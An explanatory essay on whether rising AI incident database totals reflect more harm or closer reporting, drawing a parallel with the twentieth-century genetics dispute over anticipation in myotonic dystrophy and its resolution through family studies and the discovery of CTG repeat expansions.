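# Do rising AI incident counts show more harm or closer watching? A comparison with the genetics dispute over anticipation

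## What AI incident databases count, and why their totals can rise

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, nearly caused or allegedly caused harm. Several organisations record these events in public databases so that developers and regulators can learn from them, much as aviation authorities record accidents and near misses. The databases now include car crashes, wrongful arrests that followed a false facial recognition match, voice-cloning scams, court filings with invented citations, and suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Their yearly totals have risen steeply since 2022. AI may be doing more damage, but totals can also rise because more people use AI or because journalists and editors catch a larger share of what goes wrong. Nobody can tell from the totals alone which explanation is right.

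Geneticists faced a similar problem for most of the twentieth century. Some inherited diseases seemed to begin at a younger age in each generation of a family, a pattern geneticists called anticipation. Critics argued that the pattern came from how doctors found the families. To compare the two problems, we first need to know what the databases count.

### Who decides what enters

Most of the yearly figures in circulation come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a news article, a court filing or a social media post, and human editors decide whether to include it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions so far, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in incidents they happen to read about rather than searching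 for them.

The database's editors follow Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. An editor has to identify a specific event, an AI system, a causal link between them, a harm or credible near harm, and at least one adequate source. The causal test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A lawyer filing a brief with invented citations counts as an incident, but a colleague catching those citations in a private draft normally does not. A robot that lurches about until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard worked.

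The AIID's editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They count events, and file every article about the same event under one number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, about four reports per incident. More coverage of one event therefore adds reports but should not add incidents. Coverage raises the AIID total only when it brings in events the editors did not already have.

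The second large collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and software does nearly all the sorting. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related group as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. The pipeline processes events between one and four days old, so a later article, such as one on a lawsuit filed a year after a crash, will probably become a separate event, whereas an AIID editor would attach it to the existing record. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the monitor also picks up trend stories that describe no single event.

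The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the AIID's own records, though it often appears beside these two databases as if it were another count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model sorts the AIID's reports by type of risk, cause and severity. Any event missing from the AIID is also missing from the tracker, so a rise in the tracker cannot confirm a rise in the AIID. The OECD monitor is a better check, but a limited one, because it and the AIID both rely on the news and probably draw on many of the same stories. If newspapers became more interested in AI failures, both counts would rise.

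### The yearly totals

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the standard figures: 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The annual number had stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID's figure for the whole of 2025. Most of that gap must come from differences in method, since both collections cover the same world.

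The news site TechRound reported that Cybernews counted 346 cases in the AIID for 2025, 16 fewer than the Index. TechRound gives no date for the count. Cybernews most likely counted before the editors had finished adding 2025 events, although it may also have left out some entries.

Each record has one date for the incident and another for the record's creation. The editors date the incident to the day the harm occurred, if they can establish it, but may not create the record until years later. Late additions are therefore routine, and the AI Index warns in a footnote that they keep changing the totals for past years. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, repeats the warning.

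Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed the 148 records that the AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 37 are for incidents in 2025, at least four are for incidents in 2024, and a handful go back as far as 2020. Some were added late because of ordinary delay, and others came from deliberate searches of older coverage. The Index appeared in April, so it could not have included any of them. Unless the editors merged or removed other records, the total for 2025 had risen from the Index's 362 to at least 399 by the end of July.

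This also affects the comparison between years. The 2025 edition of the Index had already given 233 for 2024, so the 2026 edition may have reused that number without a recount. If it did, the comparison is fairer than it looks, because each year's total was counted a few months after the year ended. A recount would have favoured 2024, whose incidents had had twelve more months to be added to the database. Either way, the ratio between the two totals depends on when each was counted.

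The rate at which editors create records is another series, easily confused with the yearly totals. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reported 108 new records for November 2025 to January 2026, compared with 148 for May to July. By mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1828, about 210 numbers beyond the last one in the July batch. These figures measure how much material the editors processed and give little indication of when the harm took place.

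### Three factors behind one number

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw incident count mixes at least three things: how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely an observer is to notice and report the harm. The relation between them can take the form of a product:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of AI use that could lead to harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per use is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. Reporting probability is the chance that somebody recognises a harmful event, reports it and gets it into a given database. "Harmful event" here means anything, including a near harm, that would meet the database's rule if the editors knew of it.

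The equation is true by definition, because exposure × (harmful events ÷ exposure) × (recorded incidents ÷ harmful events) simplifies to recorded incidents. No data could refute it, and it explains nothing by itself. It is useful for showing how much remains unknown when someone quotes a total.

Between 2024 and 2025 the Index's figure grew by a factor of 362/233, or 1.55. This factor is the product of the changes in AI use, harm per use and the probability that a harm is reported, so it can't show how much each one changed. If AI use tripled over that year, then harm per use multiplied by reporting probability must have fallen to 1.55/3, or about 0.52 of its earlier value. AI may have become about half as harmful per use while reporting probability stayed the same, or harm per use may have stayed the same while editors caught about half as large a share of the harm. Harm per use may also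 have doubled while reporting probability fell to about a quarter. Each row of the following table fits the two published totals equally well. The numbers are factors of change from 2024 to 2025, so 1 means no change.

| Scenario | Exposure | Harm per use | Reporting probability | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm per use changed | 1 | 1.55 | 1 | 1.55 |
| Only use changed | 1.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.55 |
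| Only reporting changed | 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Use tripled, reporting steady | 3 | 0.52 | 1 | 1.55 |
| Use tripled, reporting doubled | 3 | 0.26 | 2 | 1.55 |
| Use tripled, harm per use doubled | 3 | 2 | 0.26 | 1.55 |

To find any one factor, a researcher needs evidence about the other two from outside the database. Such evidence exists for some kinds of exposure, but no single unit covers everything in the AIID. Robotaxi use can be measured in miles and chatbot use in conversations, but miles and conversations cannot be added together. The equation therefore works best for one kind of harm at a time. Applied to the whole database, it yields averages, which can shift without any system changing. If people moved from a safe use of AI to a riskier one, overall harm per use would rise even though both uses were as dangerous as before.

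Reporting probability is the hardest of the three to pin down because it depends on several steps. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages. Someone must detect the harm and recognise AI as its cause. A record of it must survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fall within the database's scope. An incident that fails at any stage never appears, and the losses compound. In an invented example where four in five events got through each stage, about 26 per cent would reach the database. If 86 per cent got through each stage instead, about 40 per cent would. These six small improvements, each unlikely to be noticed, would raise the count by a factor of 1.54, nearly as much as it rose from 2024 to 2025.

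In the OECD monitor, one event can produce several entries, so the last term is the average number of entries per event rather than a probability. That average can also rise with no change in harm, for instance when the press follows stories for longer.

A wider definition also raises the total. The equation compares two years properly only if "harmful event" means the same thing in both. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what an AI incident is. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a rule set that grows as new cases come up. Under the October 2026 version of its guide, for example, one disinformation campaign can count twice, because editors may keep one record for the whole campaign and another for a single episode within it if the episode is separately documented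 and useful to have on file.

The OECD changed its method more abruptly, replacing its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024. Its staff are relabelling the older entries by the new method, which should make the series consistent once they finish. The AIID's guide applies by default to new and actively revised records, so an old record may still reflect an old rule. I would not assume that changing definitions explain much of the rise in the AIID, since nobody has published a count of how many records depend on them.

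### What "worse" could mean

People who say AI harm is getting worse may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

They may mean that total harm has risen. In the equation, this is exposure multiplied by harm per use, and it matters to a hospital or a police force that has to deal with the victims. They may mean that harm per use has risen, which matters to someone deciding whether to get into a robotaxi, or to a regulator judging whether a product's safeguards work. Or they may mean that the typical incident has become more serious.

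The total number of incidents can rise while their rate and average severity fall. If a robotaxi fleet triples its mileage and halves its crashes per mile, its total crashes rise by half. If most of the additional crashes are scraped bumpers, the average crash also becomes milder. A headline reporting "50 per cent more crashes" would be accurate, but passengers would be wrong to conclude that the cars had become more dangerous to ride in.

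The AIID adds one to its total for each incident, regardless of severity. The batch from summer 2026 includes an automated name-reader that reportedly skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona and a targeting system that was reportedly implicated in a deadly strike on a primary school in Iran. Each counts as one incident, as does the case of a moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake. A year with more incidents could therefore involve less harm than the year before, or far more.

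Weighting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on the weights. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently rated 10 incidents, each on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That score is usually labelled "fair". Ten incidents are too few to establish how reliable such ratings can be. Still, any claim that incidents are becoming more severe depends on this kind of judgement, and the two reviewers often disagreed after reading the same reports.

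Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of coverage bias. A total alone shows only that the editors have documented at least that many events that fit their rules. To conclude that any of the three kinds of worsening has occurred, one has to know how the events came to be documented, and the genetics dispute helps with that step.

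### Anticipation and ascertainment

Anticipation is a pattern in which an inherited disease starts earlier, and often more severely, in each successive generation of a family. For example, a woman might develop a muscle disease at 62, her son at 41, and his daughter at 19. A doctor who saw those ages might suspect that something in the inherited material gets worse as it passes from parent to child. The question is urgent for the family because it affects what the granddaughter's own children can expect.

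Ascertainment is the process by which researchers learn of cases and enter them in a dataset. In this family, the doctor began with the granddaughter, because she fell ill young and came to the clinic, and only then asked about her relatives. She is the index case, the patient through whom the doctor found the family. Her brother may carry the same mutation and be due to fall ill at 60, but he is healthy today, so nobody records an age of onset for him. Her grandmother would be unlikely to appear in the record with an onset at 19, because a woman that ill at that age might never have had children. The youngest generation can therefore supply only early cases, while the oldest supplies mostly late ones. This process could produce ages of 62, 41 and 19 even if the disease struck at the same range of ages in every generation. A false pattern that arises because some cases are more likely than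 others to enter the dataset is called ascertainment bias.

As in the genetics dispute, the chance that an AI incident gets recorded depends on when it happened, which can distort the trend over time. If editors missed the same share of incidents every year, the total would be too low but its growth rate would be about right, whereas a changing share makes the growth rate wrong too. In 2025, many reporters were watching for chatbot failures and a database was ready to record them, while a comparable failure in 2013 had to be remembered and searched for years later.

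The comparison is useful because the geneticists could not settle their argument by collecting more families in the same way. More families found through young patients would only have produced the same slope with more confidence. They had to work out where the two explanations' predictions differed, and where to find a case in which only one explanation could apply. Anyone interpreting a rising count of AI incidents has to do the same.

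## Why Pearson and Penrose called anticipation a product of selection

Doctors expected inherited disease to worsen from one generation to the next long before they called this pattern anticipation. *Coming Full Circle* (Friedman, 2008), a history of the idea, describes the influence of the French psychiatrist Bénédict Morel, who argued in 1857 that some families declined over successive generations. In his account, the first generation might have a nervous temperament and loose morals, and the fourth might be severely disabled and never have children. Morel called this process degeneration and blamed it on drink, hunger, industrial surroundings and heredity.

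In 1905 the British eye surgeon Edward Nettleship introduced the word "anticipation" for a disease that begins at an earlier age in the younger generation of a family. He had found this pattern in several families with hereditary cataract. He borrowed the term from doctors, who already said that a recurrent fever "anticipated" when each attack began at an earlier hour than the one before. By 1910 he had also reported the pattern in diabetes, familial jaundice and Leber's disease, a hereditary loss of sight.

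Nettleship sent a paper on the subject to Frederick Mott, pathologist to the London County Asylums, who applied the idea to insanity. Mott compared the ages at which parents and their children fell ill when both had been asylum patients. In January 1911 he wrote that anticipation "almost invariably occurs" in such pairs and called it a rule. By May he was calling it a law. He also noticed that insanity seldom ran beyond three generations of a family. He concluded that inherited insanity grew worse until it died out, because the youngest patients were disabled from birth or broke down in adolescence and had no children. Mott thought a relative who was still well at 25 had probably escaped it and could safely marry.

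Better evidence came from myotonic dystrophy, an inherited disease in which muscles waste and are slow to relax after they contract. Mott had combined many kinds of mental illness, but the German ophthalmologist Bruno Fleischer studied this one disease. People with it often develop cataracts, which Fleischer used to trace different families back to shared ancestors who seemed to have had no muscle disease. In 1918 he reported that the disease began earlier and was more severe in each generation. The Swiss researcher Hans Frey, who extended this work, described the usual sequence across generations as cataract in old age, then an earlier cataract with mild muscle symptoms, then cataract in youth with severe dystrophy. Fleischer explained this pattern as degeneration, much as Morel would have, and expected such families to die out.

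### Pearson's objection

Karl Pearson, a statistician, directed the Galton Laboratory for National Eugenics in London. After Mott presented his figures to a eugenics congress in July 1912, Pearson replied in the journal *Nature*. He argued that Mott's method would show anticipation even if the disease did not strike earlier in the younger generation and age of onset did not run in families. Every parent in Mott's pairs had stayed alive and well enough to have a child, which people who became insane before 25 were much less likely to do, even if they recovered. The children were included whether or not they had become parents, so their illness could have begun at any age.

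Pearson illustrated the point with violent deaths. If we collect families in which a parent and a child both died by violence, none of the parents will have died under twenty, because they would not have become parents, but some of the children will have died as infants. Violent death will therefore seem to come earlier in the second generation, although the age at which it happens is not inherited. Researchers now call such a comparison a negative control. The supposed cause cannot operate in it, so any trend must come from the method.

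Pearson concluded that Mott's anticipation was "wholly spurious", which was more than he had shown. As Friedman points out, Pearson's argument assumed from the start that anticipation did not exist. That is a fair way to test whether selection could produce the appearance of anticipation, but it is not evidence that Mott's families had none. Pearson also mentioned a second "grievous fallacy" in Mott's method and promised to reveal it once Mott had answered the first. Friedman found no sign that Pearson ever published it.

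Mott replied in 1913 that he could not argue mathematics with Pearson, but he offered a new comparison. Among the asylum patients who were children of insane parents, 71.9 per cent had entered before 35, against 40 per cent of all admissions. He reasoned that the two groups should have entered at the same ages if the children fell ill no earlier than other people. This comparison was an improvement because the general admissions were not limited to people who had children, but the groups still differed in other ways. The general admissions included many people with general paralysis, a late effect of syphilis that usually appears in middle age. Mott could also count a pair only if both parent and child had already been admitted, which favoured children who fell ill young.

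### Penrose's five causes

Lionel Penrose, a psychiatrist and geneticist, took over the Galton chair in 1945. *The problem of anticipation in pedigrees of dystrophia myotonica* (Penrose, 1948) tried to explain away anticipation in the disease where it looked most convincing. He used a survey that his colleague Julia Bell had published the year before. Bell had calculated that the difference in age at onset between generations was far too large to be due to chance, but she listed several possible biases and declined to call it anticipation. In most of the 51 parent-child pairs that Penrose tabulated from her data, the child had fallen ill 20 to 40 years younger than the parent.

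He offered five causes for this. The first, which was Pearson's, is that people who fall ill young have fewer children. This is true of myotonic dystrophy. Friedman cites a 1994 study by Die-Smulders and colleagues, who followed one large family and found that the disease tended to disappear from it, partly because patients with early onset had no children.

The next bias affects which children are included. Researchers notice and publish cases that begin early because they are striking, and they tend to miss children who will fall ill late, like the healthy brother in the family described earlier.

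A simple example shows how these two biases can create the appearance of anticipation. Suppose onset is equally likely at age 20, 40 or 60 in both parents and children, so the average is 40 for each and there is no anticipation. If people with onset at 20 have no children, the affected parents all fell ill at 40 or 60, and their average age of onset is 50. Their children's average is still 40, which gives a false gap of 10 years. If observation also stops before the children reach 60, only those with onset at 20 or 40 are counted. Their average is 30, and the false gap grows to 20 years.

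Penrose's third cause, which is less obvious, is that a family attracts attention when a parent and a child are ill at about the same time, because one doctor can then examine both. If a mother was 30 when her son was born and they fall ill in the same year, he is 30 years younger at onset than she is. Collecting families in which both are ill at the same time therefore means collecting families that show anticipation.

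The table uses the same three ages and gives the number of years from the parent's onset to the child's, for a parent who was 30 when the child was born. A minus sign means that the child fell ill first.

| | Child's onset at 20 | Child's onset at 40 | Child's onset at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent's onset at 20** | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| **Parent's onset at 40** | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| **Parent's onset at 60** | −10 | 10 | 30 |

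Parent and child fall ill within ten years of each other in only three of the nine combinations, and in all three the child is younger at onset. In the combinations where the child is older at onset, the two onsets are 50 or 70 years apart. To record one of those pairs, a researcher would need to follow the family for half a century or have very good family records.

To quantify this bias, Penrose assumed that researchers find every pair who fall ill in the same year, half of those who fall ill 30 years apart, and none of those 60 years apart. If we apply his rates to the table and assume that the chance of discovery falls steadily in between, the average gap among the pairs found is about 14 years. Timing alone produces this gap, because the calculation assumes that every patient has as many children as anyone else. If people with onset at 20 have no children, the gap rises to about 17 years.

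The last two causes on Penrose's list are conditions that the disease must meet. Its age of onset must vary a good deal, and the child's age of onset must not match the parent's too closely. If every child fell ill at exactly the parent's age, no method of choosing families could produce a gap. Myotonic dystrophy met both conditions. The correlation between parents' and children's ages of onset was only 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

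Bell saw a gap in this argument, and Penrose printed her remark. She suggested that some unknown mechanism might lower the age of onset by 10 or 20 years in every generation. Parents' and children's ages of onset could then be closely correlated, with the child's always lower.

Bell had also looked for a way around Pearson's problem. An affected uncle need not have had children to appear in a family tree, so comparing uncles and aunts with their nephews and nieces ought to remove the effect of selecting parents. She tried this in 1943 on other muscular dystrophies and published a similar table for myotonic dystrophy in 1947. The older generation still fell ill later. Penrose answered that brothers and sisters resemble each other in age of onset, with a correlation of 0.66, so a researcher who picks late-onset parents also picks late-onset uncles and aunts. This is a good answer, but it explains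 only part of the effect. Given that correlation, uncles and aunts should share about two-thirds of the delay that selection produces in parents, so the gap between the generations should be smaller when they replace the parents in the comparison.

### A genetic explanation for the variation

Penrose still had to explain why one disease began at such different ages, and why siblings were so much more alike in age at onset than parents and children. A person has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. He supposed that a single faulty copy, M, causes myotonic dystrophy and that the normal copy influences when it begins. One common version of the normal copy, m1, would bring on severe disease early, while another, m2, would allow a mild disease that started late.

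An affected parent passes on either M or the normal copy. An affected child has received M from that parent and a normal copy from the healthy one, so the affected parent's normal copy, which shaped the parent's illness, does not affect the child's. Affected siblings each get one of the healthy parent's two copies and have an even chance of getting the same one. This would make siblings more alike than parents and children, which is the pattern in Bell's data.

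Taken alone, though, it predicts a correlation of 0.5 between siblings and roughly none between parents and children. Penrose used his assumed rates of discovery to account for the gap between these predictions and the observed correlations. After he had also assigned frequencies to m1 and m2, his model gave 0.71 for siblings and 0.33 for parents and children. The parent-child figure is very close to the observed 0.32. For siblings, Friedman gives the observed value as 0.66 in one passage and 0.71 in another, and both are close to the model's figure.

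The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Friedman found that Penrose gave no source for his rates of discovery, and a model with several adjustable quantities can reproduce two correlations without being true. Penrose did have some biological support, since geneticists knew of comparable effects in the wings of fruit flies and in human blood groups. But modifying genes of this kind only make the age of onset vary more widely. They do not lower it from one generation to the next, so Penrose had to attribute the whole downward trend to selection.

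### The missing pairs

Penrose had shown that selection can produce the pattern. His arithmetic is sound and holds for any disease with a variable age of onset, whether or not the disease also has real anticipation. He then inferred that selection had produced the pattern in myotonic dystrophy, but this inference depended on the existence of a particular group of people.

If the age of onset does not really fall, then for every pair in which the parent falls ill at 60 and the child at 20, there should be roughly one in which the parent falls ill at 20 and the child at 60. Early illness makes such parents rarer, but it does not rule them out. Penrose called these the complementary pairs. His table contained none, so he inferred that researchers had missed at least as many family trees as they had recorded, which he thought "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption".

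The empty part of the table, where pairs of an early-onset parent and a late-onset child would appear, was consistent with both explanations. Researchers would have missed most such pairs if they existed, for the reasons Penrose gave, and there were few or none to find if anticipation was real. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers had to look in families where they would have seen such a pair.

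Some evidence of that kind already existed. Fleischer, and later Karl Henke and Siegfried Seeger, had followed families with myotonic dystrophy through five or more generations without reporting severe cases in the early generations. Friedman considers this a serious problem for Penrose, and supposes that he attributed the absence to poor records and faulty memories. That explanation is somewhat plausible, because families forget relatives who died young, and the direct ancestors in any family tree are by definition people who had children. The ancestors' brothers and sisters would have been better evidence, but least was known about them.

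No one found the complementary pairs. The Dutch neurologist Christiaan Höweler and his colleagues, who finally refuted Penrose's explanation, wrote in *Anticipation in myotonic dystrophy* (1989) that it had rested only on theoretical arguments.

### Why most geneticists agreed with Penrose

Several researchers had already reached the same view for other diseases. The German physician Wilhelm Weinberg published a version of Pearson's argument in 1914, and the American geneticist Charles Davenport applied one to Huntington's disease in 1915. The German psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin endorsed anticipation in schizophrenia in 1916, but Weinberg's reasoning had changed his mind by 1923. Penrose's paper differed mainly in that it addressed the hardest case and added a genetic explanation to the statistics.

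Geneticists also had a general reason for attributing anticipation to a known form of bias rather than an unknown form of inheritance. They understood genes as stable units that pass unchanged from parent to child, apart from rare mutations. A gene that deteriorated a little with each generation did not fit this view, and Penrose noted that work on animals and plants offered no support for one. Doctors who believed in anticipation could describe it but not explain how it worked.

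Curt Stern's *Principles of Human Genetics*, which became a standard textbook, adopted Penrose's account within a year. Stern recognized that if onset varied at random, family trees with earlier onset in the older generation should be as common as the reverse, and they were not. He attributed their absence to selection and thought it justified to treat anticipation as a statistical effect "until proved to the contrary", which left the burden of proof with the doctors. Arnold Sorsby's *Clinical Genetics* (1953) said that cases of later onset in later generations had been observed, but not by whom. Of the 24 textbooks from 1959 to 1970 that Friedman examined, half left anticipation out and half rejected it.

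Penrose's position helped his argument gain acceptance. He ran the Galton Laboratory and edited the journal that published his paper, and many of the next generation of human geneticists trained or worked with him. They were setting up a new profession and writing its first textbooks when the argument appeared.

Friedman disputes that geneticists rejected anticipation because of its link with eugenics, the movement to improve a population by controlling who has children, although Mott's law had grown out of Morel's degeneration and the Nazi sterilisation programme might have given them reason to drop ideas with that ancestry. Many eugenicists had turned against anticipation from 1912 onwards, because Mott used it to argue that insane families would die out without sterilisation. In 1914 Pearson's colleague David Heron attacked Mott for telling healthy relatives over 25 that they could marry,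 because Heron thought eugenicists should discourage them. British opponents of sterilisation were still citing Mott's law in the 1930s. Penrose also opposed sterilisation, but he rejected the law as a relic of the outdated biology that eugenicists relied on. People on both sides of the political argument found reasons to reject anticipation, so politics alone cannot account for their agreement.

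Some doctors never accepted that anticipation was a product of selection. The Swiss geneticist David Klein, who had examined patients with myotonic dystrophy, kept reporting anticipation in the disease through the 1950s. Höweler, a neurologist, told Friedman that he needed several readings and four years of analysis to work out what was wrong with Penrose's paper.

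## How anticipation in myotonic dystrophy was shown to be real

Penrose's explanation depended on complementary pairs, in which a parent who fell ill early has a child who falls ill late. In *A Clinical and Genetic Study in Myotonic Dystrophy*, Höweler (1986) sought to check whether these pairs existed. If they were as common as pairs in which the parent fell ill late and the child early, only a few things could explain why they were missing. Some children might carry the mutation but not yet be ill. Some parents might have fallen ill young and died before any doctor studied the family. Early illness might also have kept some people from having children. Höweler set out to estimate how many missing pairs each reason could explain.

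He asked because patients with mild symptoms wanted to know how ill their children would be. If onset varied at random, as Penrose supposed, a doctor could tell them very little.

### Fourteen families in Rotterdam

Between 1970 and 1977, a neurology department in Rotterdam saw 51 patients with myotonic dystrophy. Höweler wanted to study all their families, which would have spared him from choosing among them, but many relatives lived too far away or declined. He settled on 14 families, reached through 22 index patients. Each family had at least three affected members across at least two generations. He gathered findings on 264 people, 133 of whom had the disease.

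He examined relatives' muscles rather than relying on them to report symptoms. In most cases he also looked at the lens of the eye with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light, or tested a hand muscle for abnormal electrical discharges. Of the 125 affected people he examined himself, 13 had no muscle trouble that an ordinary examination could detect.

Ages of onset were harder to establish, especially for parents who had been ill for decades. Höweler accepted only four signs that the disease had begun: painless cramps, usually in the hands; weakness of the face, throat, neck, hands or feet; failing sight from a cataract; and, in the child of an affected mother, a recognisable set of problems at birth. He ignored hair loss, bowel trouble and lethargy because healthy people have them too. He asked only for the decade of onset, and helped patients place it using their school years,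 marriage and the births of their children. These answers were imprecise, but accepting them kept people in the study. Sarah Bundey and Cedric Carter, who asked for exact ages in a 1972 study, had to drop 12 of the 23 parents of their index patients.

Höweler used a separate rule for relatives with no symptoms. If he found weakness or myotonia when he examined them, he counted their age that day as the age of onset. If only the lens or the electrical test was abnormal, he added five years. The rule probably favours anticipation a little, because children are younger than their parents on the day of the visit. He would record an onset at 30 for a woman of 25 whose myotonia showed only on the electrical test, though she might notice nothing until she was 50.

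The families contained 78 pairs of affected parents and children. After Höweler removed every pair that included an index patient, 61 remained, and in 60 of them (98 per cent) the child had fallen ill at least one decade earlier than the parent. The average gap was 2.9 decades. In the remaining pair, the mother and daughter both reported onset in their thirties. Höweler suspected the mother had dated hers too early, since 27 years later she still had no sign of the disease except myotonia.

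### Where the missing pairs could be

Excluding index patients corrects for the bias of counting the striking early case that brought a family to the clinic. The remaining pairs are relatives Höweler found by tracing the family tree.

The remedy is incomplete because siblings tend to fall ill at similar ages, so a family found through a young patient will often have other young patients in the same generation. This is less of a problem in Höweler's sample because his index patients fell ill at very different ages. Four had been ill from birth, and three had fallen ill in their fifties.

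The exclusion also does not correct the other biases Penrose described, which concern fertility, carriers who are still healthy, and families in which parent and child fall ill at about the same time. Höweler may even have favoured such families by requiring patients in two generations. He therefore had to count what these biases could have hidden.

Höweler began with the healthy carriers. Each child of a carrier has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation, so about half of those at risk should eventually show signs of it. He found signs in 102 of 224 people, or 46 per cent, after excluding index patients and the branches he had mostly been unable to examine. Half would have been 112, so only about ten carriers remained undetected. To balance the 60 pairs that showed anticipation, another 60 apparently healthy relatives would have had to fall ill, bringing the affected share to 72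 per cent. His preference for families with several patients may have raised the 46 per cent somewhat, leaving more than ten carriers undetected, but it is unlikely to have hidden 60.

To check earlier generations, Höweler collected information on 28 parents of the oldest patients, who had, or might have, passed on the mutation. Nineteen seemed to have had no symptoms. Seven had probably had the disease in old age, mainly as cataracts, and two had probably fallen ill in their forties, at a later age than their children. None had fallen ill at a younger age than their children. Two patients did recall an uncle who seemed to have developed the disease younger than they had, so families could remember such a person, which counts against the objection Penrose could have raised about poor memories. Thomasen, who studied 21 Danish families in the 1940s, had even searched family portraits for the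 slack face typical of the disease. Höweler counted more than 150 families, including those in his own study, in which doctors had asked about dead parents without finding a complementary pair.

The last possibility was that the missing children had never been born. Men who fell ill in their teens had an average of 0.25 children, against 1.48 for the healthy brothers in these families. Women who fell ill in their teens had 1.15, against 1.97 for the healthy sisters. Höweler calculated that with normal fertility the early-onset patients would have had about 46 more children, 23 of them with the mutation. Even if all 23 had fallen ill late, which is far more than chance would produce, they would not have offset the 60. Adding the ten undetected carriers brings the total to only 33.

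Höweler also checked some of the families he had left out. He had enough information to compare 15 parent-child pairs from these families, and in all 15 the child had fallen ill at a younger age than the parent.

Höweler's evidence on severity was weaker. Mental symptoms were worse in the child in 26 of 50 parent-child pairs and worse in the parent in three, but cataracts were usually worse in the parent, who had often had the disease for longer. He graded the symptoms himself and acknowledged that an examiner may lean towards the theory he prefers. His thesis called anticipation a true biological phenomenon, but *Anticipation in myotonic dystrophy*, the 1989 paper that brought the results to a wider audience, concluded only that it "may be inherent" in the transmission of the disease.

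### A second test with genetic markers

A separate group reached the same result in *Anticipation in myotonic dystrophy. I* (1992), a study of 201 members of nine families. In 44 of 49 affected parent-child pairs, the child fell ill in an earlier decade of life than the parent, and in the other five both fell ill in the same decade of life. The researchers excluded nine pairs that involved index patients because they could bias the result. They found the disease in 55 per cent of the children of affected parents, slightly more than the expected half, which suggests that they missed few carriers.

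They could learn more than Höweler about the children who seemed healthy, because inherited DNA markers close to the gene often showed which of the parent's two copies a child had received. Among 42 children without symptoms, they identified one carrier, ruled out the mutation in 28, and remained uncertain about 13. If all 13 had been carriers and had fallen ill later than their parents, they and the known carrier would have made 14 complementary pairs, compared with 44 pairs with anticipation.

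The group also allowed for reduced fertility. It estimated that the early-onset patients would otherwise have had 25 more affected children, and that without anticipation only seven of these would have fallen ill earlier than their parents. After this correction, the published tally was 53 pairs with anticipation and 13 without. Adding the 25 hypothetical children to the original 49 pairs gives a less lopsided result, 51 to 23. Also removing nine anticipating pairs for the index patients leaves 42 to 23. Pairs with anticipation are still the majority after these harsh adjustments, though the result is less overwhelming than 44 to nothing.

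### A repeat that grows between generations

The British geneticist Peter Harper had once accepted Penrose's view. In *New genes for old diseases* (1996), he wrote that by 1990 it was clear that anticipation was real, but nobody knew of a biological mechanism that could produce it. In 1991 researchers traced fragile X syndrome, an inherited form of intellectual disability, to an unstable stretch of DNA. From this, those searching for the myotonic dystrophy gene learned what sort of change to look for.

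Researchers found the mutation within a year. Harley, Brook and colleagues (1992), in *Expansion of an unstable DNA region and phenotypic variation in myotonic dystrophy*, isolated a piece of DNA and used it to detect fragments found only in people with the disease. Brook, McCurrach and colleagues (1992), in *Molecular basis of myotonic dystrophy*, identified the unstable part as a repeated sequence of three DNA letters, CTG. It lies near the end of the DMPK gene, in a section that the cell copies into RNA but does not translate into protein. Unaffected people had between 5 and 27 copies of the triplet. Patients with the mildest disease had at least 50, and in severe cases the repeated stretch was thousands of letters long. A mutation that lengthens a short repeated stretch of DNA is called a repeat expansion. In 1993 researchers found that another repeat expansion causes Huntington's disease,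 a fatal brain disorder.

GeneReviews' *Myotonic Dystrophy Type 1*, a clinical reference last revised in 2024, gives these ranges:

| CTG repeats | Usual effect | Usual age at onset |
|---|---|---|
| 5–34 | None | – |
| 35–49 | No symptoms, but the repeat may grow in the children | – |
| 50 to about 150 | Cataracts, mild myotonia | 20–70 |
| About 100 to 1,000 | Muscle weakness, myotonia, cataracts, often heart trouble | 10–30 |
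| Over 1,000 | Severe weakness from birth, often intellectual disability | Birth to 10 |

The ranges of repeat length for different severities overlap, and GeneReviews advises doctors not to predict severity from repeat length. Still, longer repeats go with more severe disease on average. A study of 272 patients, *Correlation between CTG trinucleotide repeat length and frequency of severe congenital myotonic dystrophy* (1992), found that infants with the severe congenital form and their mothers both had longer repeats on average than other patients.

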